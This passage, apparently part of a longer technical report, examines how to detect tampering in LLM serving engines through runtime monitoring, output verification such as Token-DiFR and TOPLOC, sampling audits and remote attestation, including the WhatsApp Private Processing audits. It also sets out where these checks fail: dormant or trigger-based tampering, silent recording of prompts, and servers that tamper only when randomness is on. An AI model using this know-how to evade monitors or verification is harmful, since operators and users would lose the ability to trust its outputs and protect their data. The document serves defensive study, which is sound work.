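The registry row refers to a store of models, but ATT&CK recommends a similar check for container images. That check would expose an employee who uploaded a tampered image from their own account, but not one who submitted it through the approved build system.

The mapping comes from a position paper and is a proposal, not the result of a detection test.

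### How much traffic would a copy of every prompt add?

Suppose a server handles a million requests a day, each with 2,000 tokens of prompt and response combined. A token of English text is about 4 bytes.

1. Each request contains 2,000 × 4 = 8,000 bytes of text.
2. A million requests contain 8 billion bytes, or 8 GB.
3. At 8 bits to the byte, that is 64 billion bits a day.
4. Spread over the 86,400 seconds in a day, it comes to about 0.74 million bits a second, or 0.74 Mbit/s.

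A copy of everything users and the model wrote would therefore use less than 0.1% of an ordinary 1 Gbit/s connection, and compression would reduce that further.

The copy would also be small next to the server's normal traffic. If 500 of the 2,000 tokens are the response, and the server streams them one at a time with about 200 bytes of labels around each, the labels alone come to 100 GB a day. The copy would then add about 8% to outgoing traffic, and demand for the service could easily change by more than that from one day to the next. Downloading the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model, at 2 bytes per parameter, moves 140 GB, about the same as 17 days of copied conversations.

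Alerts based on machine load have a similar weakness. *The National Research Platform* (2025) describes a shared scientific cluster whose managers wanted to catch people secretly mining cryptocurrency. Their first alerts, for overloaded machines, often flagged legitimate research, so they switched to Falco, which could report which programs were running.

An unexpected destination is a much better signal than traffic volume. If an engine is supposed to contact only two internal addresses, any connection to a third is suspicious, even if it carries only one person's prompts. The signal weakens as the list of approved addresses grows, so it is less useful on a gateway. Prompts and outputs copied to an approved log collector would not stand out, so the operator also has to control who can read the logs.

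### How often does monitoring catch an attack?

There seem to be no published measurements of how well a security monitor detects tampering in a GPU serving engine. The nearest evidence is about AI agents and malicious model files.

*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Falco's default rules on system calls recorded from 4,047 sessions in which a coding agent worked inside a fresh container. In some sessions, the agent's tools, files or instructions were malicious. At least one rule fired in every session, so Falco would have caught every attack but also raised a false alarm in every harmless session. The number of rules that fired barely separated attacks from other sessions, scoring 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

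The rules performed badly because they suit long-running servers, where a new shell or a hidden temporary file is unusual. A coding agent produces both all the time. A serving engine is much closer to what Falco's developers had in mind, so the default rules should raise fewer false alarms there, though some rules would still need adjusting. For example, one rule fired when the agent opened common system files such as the list of user accounts, which many ordinary Linux programs also open.

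Detectors trained on the recordings did far better. The test most similar to tampering with serving code used tool servers with altered source code. A small language model, trained to judge summaries of system calls, caught 98.1% of 731 attacks and wrongly flagged 2.6% of the other 1,140 sessions. A scanner that read only the tools' published descriptions caught 15.9%. Of the 82 altered versions, 52 behaved differently but kept the same description, which left the scanner little to detect.

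Even a 2.6% false-alarm rate could be too high. If the detector checked 20 containers once an hour, it would raise about 12 false alarms a day, and staff might soon stop reading them. The test also used the same kinds of attack as the detector's training data.

Another experiment supports monitoring network destinations. When King and colleagues retrained the detector without outside network addresses or the names of temporary files, its score on kinds of attack it hadn't trained on fell from 0.92 to 0.76. Part of that drop may be an artifact of the experiment, because the simulated attacks sent data to addresses reserved for testing, which normal programs never contact.

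Digregorio and colleagues had better results with their short lists of allowed actions. The lists caught all 27 exploits in the main test, including four based on a flaw that was not yet public. The researchers then loaded 77,974 model files from Hugging Face and got 23 alerts. They inspected all 23 by hand and found them all malicious. They didn't inspect the other files in the same way, so nobody knows how many malicious ones went undetected.

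These results do not apply directly to a tampered engine, because Digregorio and colleagues looked for malicious models running on trustworthy software.

### What does monitoring cost?

Most published overhead figures come from programs that don't use a GPU. *eBPF-PATROL* (2025), which describes a tool that can block suspicious system calls, reports a slowdown of less than 2.5% on typical containers. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (2026) compares how much extra processor time different eBPF sensors need, using services in Docker containers on a 24-core machine. Digregorio and colleagues measured up to about 3 seconds of extra time, but they tested on a laptop without using a GPU, and used a slower method than they would recommend for a live server.

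Runtime monitoring could well slow a GPU server very little, because most of the calculation involves few system calls. But vLLM's scheduler runs in a continuous loop on a CPU, and all the GPUs it manages wait for it. A sensor that slowed the loop slightly could delay every user's response.

eBPF tools can at least run alongside a serving engine. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) describes a vLLM installation that used them to trace requests and network traffic while handling a substantial load. The purpose was to find faults, and the tools were not security monitors. An operator can measure the cost directly by running the same speed benchmark with the sensor on and off, and comparing the time to the first token and the number of tokens per second.

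### What monitoring would miss

Many monitoring systems learn what is normal by watching a container for a few days. If the image contained tampered code from the start, the system learns the attacker's connections as normal too. A safer baseline is a written list of what the engine needs, with a reason for each entry. Digregorio and colleagues checked new entries this way, which took between 10 minutes and 3 hours each. Supporting a new framework took an experienced analyst one or two working days.

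An operator can also run each new image on an isolated machine with made-up prompts before putting it into service, and investigate every connection it attempts. This would catch code that acts immediately, but not necessarily code that waits for a date or a particular phrase. King and colleagues found inactive tampering harder to detect. When they also counted sessions in which a malicious component was present but never used, their detectors' scores fell by 0.08 to 0.18.

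Edits inside the serving process are even harder to detect. The API server already has to send the user a response, so altering it requires no extra system call. The program, connection and destination stay the same, and only the words differ. Digregorio and colleagues saw a similar result when they tested their monitor on files that other researchers had labelled malicious. It passed 21 of them, 18 of which ran hidden code that did little more than print a message. The team accepted this because the code did not harm the computer.

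An attack on a serving engine can consist entirely of changing the text of prompts or responses. eBPF can also attach to functions inside a program, as *ProfInfer* does to measure the speed of language models, so a monitor could in principle follow the text through the engine. It would still have to distinguish malicious edits from the changes that templates and parsers normally make. If it can't, the operator has to test the engine's responses.

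## Can someone outside the server detect the tampering?

Someone outside the server can often detect tampering that changes the responses. With a trusted copy of the model, they can recompute a sample of responses and look for differences that rounding doesn't explain. Tampering that only records prompts and outputs doesn't change the responses, so testing them can't reveal it. Remote attestation can expose unapproved recording code because it identifies a server's software before the customer sends a prompt, but it covers only what the hardware measures.

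### Why honest servers give different responses

GPUs round the result of every calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order depends on the type of GPU, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. A tiny difference can change which of two closely scored tokens is picked, and the rest of the response may then differ too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times on the same engine, always picking the highest-scoring token, and produced 80 different responses.

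Simply comparing a server's outputs with those of a trusted copy would therefore flag servers that nobody has tampered with. Output verification has to allow for harmless differences, but not for differences large enough to hide tampering.

### Comparing many answers at once

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares responses from the service with responses from a trusted copy. For each pair of responses to a prompt, the test counts the positions where the tokens match. It then adds the average count for pairs from the service to the average for pairs from the trusted copy, and subtracts twice the average for pairs with one response from each.

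Suppose pairs of responses from the trusted copy match in 30 positions on average, as do pairs from the service. If mixed pairs also match in 30, the result is 30 + 30 − 60 = 0, which indicates no difference. If mixed pairs match in 22, the result is 30 + 30 − 44 = 16. Shuffling the responses between the two collections many times shows how often chance alone would produce a result that large.

In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, with an average of 10 responses to each and a limit of 50 tokens per response. They set the test's false positive rate at 5%. It detected compressed and watermarked versions of a model with a median success rate of 77.4%. When they applied it to 31 commercial Llama services in the summer of 2024, the outputs of 11 differed from those of Meta's released weights. Chance would explain one or two of those. Each audit cost less than $1.

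A customer can run the test without the service's help. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of defences for hosted models, found no other way for a customer to verify responses alone. A customer without the weights can still compare a reseller with the official service, as *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) did for three unofficial resellers. According to that paper, a pass does not certify faithful serving, because the test covers only the sampled responses. Tampered code that acts only on a trigger phrase would pass if none of the test prompts contained the phrase.

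### Replaying a response

Karvonen and colleagues get much more information from each response by fixing the random seed, the number an engine uses to generate its random choices. Their method, Token-DiFR, works with unmodified vLLM, which accepts a seed with each request. At every position, the engine adds seeded noise to each candidate token's score and picks the token with the highest total. A verifier with the same weights, settings and seed can repeat the calculation.

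Take the purchasing assistant that recommends supplier A. These numbers are invented.

| Next token | Model's score | Seeded noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.1 | 0.4 | 6.5 |
| B | 3.0 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| C | 1.5 | −0.3 | 1.2 |

An untampered server returns the name A. If tampered code changes it to B, the verifier finds that B scores 2.3 points below the highest-scoring token. The verifier runs the prompt and the received text through the model in one pass instead of generating the response again. This pass often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generation does.

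In tests on vLLM, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The next table shows how well the method separated faulty servers from honest ones for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of three models. A score of 1 is perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance.

| Change on the server | 10 tokens | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 0.71 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
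| KV cache compressed to 8 bits | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Slightly more random choices | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The method detects weight compression, a common way to save money, within one long response. A small increase in randomness was still hard to detect after 10,000 tokens, although a different way of combining the scores did better on rare errors.

A single edited name is harder to detect, because these results describe batches of text. In honest runs of Llama-3.1-8B, the verifier's own settings would have ruled out about 1 token in 2,500. If such tokens are spread evenly, nearly one in five honest 500-token responses contains one. A single such token is therefore weak evidence of tampering, though one in an account number deserves investigation.

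That uncertainty disappears if the verifier can reproduce the calculation exactly. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports exact predictions of model outputs from four types of NVIDIA GPU, without special software to force identical results. The server has to report its setup and how many requests it processed together. The output then either passes or fails the check, and one changed token makes it fail.

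Customers can already reproduce responses from open models by requesting the highest-scoring token every time, which needs no shared seed. Karvonen and colleagues tested five public Llama 3.1 8B services this way in November 2025, with 2,000 prompts each. Groq and Silicon Flow came close to what they advertised. The other three differed more, and two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, were using an older chat template with an older system prompt. There was no sign of tampering, but the result suggests that changing the text before a user's message can have a measurable effect on the responses. A dishonest server could evade this test by tampering only when randomness is on.

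An operator can also replay its own traffic on a separate machine. That machine must not run the suspect image, or both copies could make the same alteration.

### Fingerprints from inside the model

In a third method, the server sends evidence along with the text. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the server record the 128 largest numbers in the model's last layer once every 32 tokens, packed into 258 bytes. A verifier runs the same text through its own copy of the model and compares the numbers. The method uses only the largest numbers because rounding affects them less.

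The comparison counts how many of the 128 numbers differ in their exponent, the part that sets their rough size. Honest servers with various GPUs and software differed in at most 28, and the method allows up to 38. Ong and colleagues also tested prompts with hidden instructions added. An instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement changed at least 95 of the numbers, one to avoid discussing poverty changed at least 74, and a short one to praise tacos changed at least 67. The method made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues expect subtler changes to a prompt to be much harder to catch.

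Karvonen and colleagues point out that fingerprints prove only that the model could have processed a piece of text, not that it wrote the text. A server could take a response from any source, run it through the genuine model, and produce valid fingerprints for it. This weakness matters more for tampering than for cost-cutting. Token-DiFR covers this gap because it also checks how the engine chose each token.

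### How many responses does someone need to check?

Suppose tampered code alters a share *p* of all responses, and an auditor checks *n* responses at random. If every check is perfect, the chance of finding at least one altered response is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the tampering alters 1 response in 1,000, each check has a 0.999 chance of landing on an untouched response. To have a 95% chance of checking at least one altered response, the auditor needs 2,995 checks, the smallest n for which 0.999ⁿ is at most 0.05.

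| Altered responses | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The number of checks needed barely depends on how busy the server is. If the sample is random, the third row requires about 3,000 checks whether the service handles 10,000 requests a day or 10 million.

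The checks are cheap. At 500 tokens each, 3,000 responses contain 1.5 million tokens, and Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of generating text at a few dollars per million tokens. Storing the prompts and responses safely until someone checks them may cost more than running the checks.

If a check recognises only half of the altered responses, the auditor needs to examine about 6,000 responses instead of 3,000. False alarms are the bigger problem. An auditor who checks 3,000 responses can expect three of them to be altered, but a method that wrongly flags 1% of honest responses would also raise about 30 false alarms. Each flagged response then needs a second, stricter test.

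The calculation also assumes that the server can't identify which responses the auditor will check. Test prompts sent from a special account are a poor sample if the code alters only other people's traffic, or waits before it acts, as one of the routers in Liu and colleagues' study did. Saving real traffic and choosing the sample afterwards works better, but is still unlikely to catch a single targeted change. If only one of a million saved responses was altered, the auditor would have to check 950,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding it.

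### Why recording leaves no mark

Recording a prompt and its response changes neither, so the tokens match on replay, the fingerprints are valid and an exact recomputation passes. A mathematical proof that the model had run correctly would also pass, because the data can be copied without affecting the calculation. Response times don't reveal the recording either, because copying a few thousand bytes adds far less delay than the normal variation in response times.

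A company can still set a trap, as Liu and colleagues did, by planting a working but worthless password in a prompt and nowhere else. This detects only a thief who tries the password, so it would probably miss a state that collects a ministry's conversations only to read them.

### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation gives the customer evidence about the server's code instead of its responses. It depends on a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine. For model serving, this is usually a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the host's own operating system can't read it. A typical connection has five steps:

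1. The processor hashes the virtual machine's initial code and configuration when it starts. This hash is the measurement.
2. The customer's program sends the server a random number.
3. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement and the random number, which prevents the server from reusing an old report.
4. The customer's program checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and looks for the measurement on a published list of approved software.
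5. If everything matches, the program encrypts the prompt so that only that virtual machine can read it.

Passing an attestation check is evidence that the server "was launched with the approved software state", in the words of *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), but the check may not cover software loaded later. For example, if a confidential virtual machine starts and then downloads a vLLM container, the measurement doesn't cover the container unless the measured software checks its digest.

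According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), each of NVIDIA's recent GPUs has a secret identity key built into the hardware and can produce a signed report with 64 measurement records for components such as firmware and settings. This report covers only the GPU's state, so the processor's report has to cover the serving engine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the GPU releases its encryption keys only after the reports pass verification, and that prompts, weights and responses stay protected on the links between the processor and GPUs.

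The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that the protection slows a Llama model with 8 billion parameters by less than 7% and one with 70 billion by almost nothing.

### WhatsApp's Private Processing

Meta uses this approach for AI features in WhatsApp, such as message summaries. Meta normally can't read WhatsApp messages, but sending them to an ordinary model server would have made them readable to the company. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) states that neither Meta nor anyone else should be able to read the data during processing. It also requires that any attempt to weaken this protection either stop the system or become publicly discoverable.

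According to Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last revised 20 October 2026), the service runs on AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs. NCC Group (2025), a security company that audited the service, describes inference running in confidential virtual machines, with Linux containers inside them as a further barrier. The phone's encrypted connection includes the attestation report and ends inside the virtual machine, so no proxy has to decrypt the messages. The published records cover system prompts as well as software images, which would make it harder to introduce a hidden instruction in a system prompt.

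A second company, Trail of Bits, spent 12 weeks on its review. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, eight of them high severity. Several involved code or settings that could change without affecting the measurement, or reports that the phone accepted too readily.

| What the auditors found | What it could have allowed |
|---|---|
| The system loaded environment variables after taking the measurement | Injected code behind a correct measurement |
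| A malicious host could add its own ACPI tables, which describe hardware and can contain code | Interference with the virtual machine's operating system |
| Reports carried no guarantee of freshness | Reuse of an old report |
| Reports were not tied to Meta's own processors | A hacked processor elsewhere posing as Meta's server |
| There were at first no checks on the NVIDIA GPUs | Processing on a GPU in an unknown state |
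| Nobody could reproduce the software images | Outsiders unable to link a measurement to source code |

The first row applies directly to serving engines. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) concludes that a TEE should never trust data outside its measurement. In an attested vLLM server, that rule would cover start-up options and environment variables, since they can switch on prompt logging or load a plugin. The operator can include them in the measurement or make the measured code reject any setting that isn't on a short list.

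heise online's *Writing Help* reports that Meta fixed most of the critical flaws before launch. It adds that, according to both audits, the system's security still depends on assumptions of trust.

### What attestation can't settle

A TEE protects against hostile software, including the host's operating system, but offers less protection against someone who can open the machine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* says that this is why companies sell confidential computing as a joint product of a chip maker and a cloud operator. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that NVIDIA did not claim its version could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. In October 2025, in an attack called TEE.fail, researchers placed a device between a processor and its memory and recovered keys that Intel's system uses to sign attestation reports. An attacker with such a key could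 sign a report for software that never ran in a TEE.

A customer can limit this by accepting reports only from a known list of processors in guarded buildings, but then has to trust whoever guards the buildings. Such a list would also have closed the gap in the fourth row of the table, where heise online says any compromised AMD processor of the right type could have impersonated the service. A criminal who has only replaced an image in a registry can't carry out physical attacks, but a dishonest host can, because it owns the machines.

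Attestation also can't show whether software is safe. If an operator had put LiteLLM 1.107.0 in a confidential virtual machine and added its measurement to the approved list, every check would have passed while the malware ran. Attestation doesn't catch ordinary flaws either. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's model servers loaded models from pickle files, which can run code, and NCC Group found unnecessary network interfaces through which a compromised host could have extracted data, according to heise online.

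Public records of approved software help because they leave evidence for others to inspect. A provider can't secretly give one customer a special build if customers' programs accept only versions that have been publicly listed. Reviewers still need to match each measurement to source code, but they couldn't do this because the images weren't reproducible.

Some customers never check the attestation report. WhatsApp's users don't have to, because the app checks it before sending a message, although Meta also writes the app. A company that calls an attested model through an ordinary web library doesn't get this protection, because the library checks the server's certificate but ignores the attestation report. The responses look the same with or without that check. One remedy is to run a small program on the company's own network that forwards prompts only after the report passes. A gateway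 outside the TEE would defeat this by decrypting the prompts first.

### What auditable inference adds

Replaying a response requires the weights, which the makers of closed models won't hand over. Mathematical proofs could avoid the need to share them, but they are slow. One system, zkLLM, proves that a model ran correctly without revealing its weights. According to Karvonen and colleagues, it takes 986 seconds to commit to the calculation for a single token from a 13-billion-parameter model, and 803 seconds to prove it. For a 2,000-token response, the commitment would take about 23 days and the proof more than 18.

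Jin and colleagues propose a compromise called AFTUNE, in which the model runs at nearly full speed on ordinary GPUs and a TEE later rechecks small pieces of the work. The provider divides the model's layers into blocks, saves the numbers that pass from one block to the next, and sends the client hashes of those numbers. The hashes prevent the provider from changing the numbers later without being detected. The client chooses which blocks to check only after receiving the hashes. For each chosen block, the TEE loads the weights and saved input, recalculates the output, and reports to the client whether it matches the saved output, without the weights leaving the provider.

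The order matters because the provider has to commit before it knows which blocks the client will check. If tampering affects 100 of 1,000 blocks, checking 10 at random gives about a 65% chance of finding it. Clients can do better by choosing blocks to suit the threat. Text added to a prompt must enter at the first block, where the client can compare the input with the prompt it sent and any agreed template. A substituted model affects every block.

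For language models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, recording added 4% to 15% to response time and produced roughly 1 to 4 MB of data per request. Checking a block took 6 to 27 seconds. A service handling a million requests a day would accumulate 1 to 4 terabytes daily, so it would have to limit how long clients can wait before an audit.

Rounding is again the weak point. At bfloat16, the 16-bit precision that most engines use, harmless rounding errors were large enough to hide deliberate changes to the model's internal numbers. Jin and colleagues therefore treat 32-bit precision as the minimum for checking responses. This doubles the memory needed for an 8-billion-parameter model's weights from about 16 GB to 32 GB, which many providers would resist. Finding a harmful change small enough to hide takes time, which makes it harder to do while a user waits, but Jin and colleagues don't treat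 this as a guarantee.

Other proposals from 2026 make different compromises. *IMMACULATE* (2026) has the server commit to the scores behind each choice and later prove, for a sample of requests, that its results stayed close enough to the full-precision model. In *TensorCommitments*, Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) report less than 1% extra work for the server on LLaMA2, and their verifier needs no powerful GPU. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to produce proofs for closed models that anyone can check on an ordinary processor.

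Jin and colleagues argue that large models don't fit inside a TEE, which is why AFTUNE checks them in pieces. That argument is weaker for providers with NVIDIA's newest hardware, which can protect a model across several GPUs. Running everything in a TEE also hides prompts from the host, which AFTUNE doesn't attempt. It runs its main computation on ordinary machines, where the provider or an intruder can read every conversation and still pass the audit.
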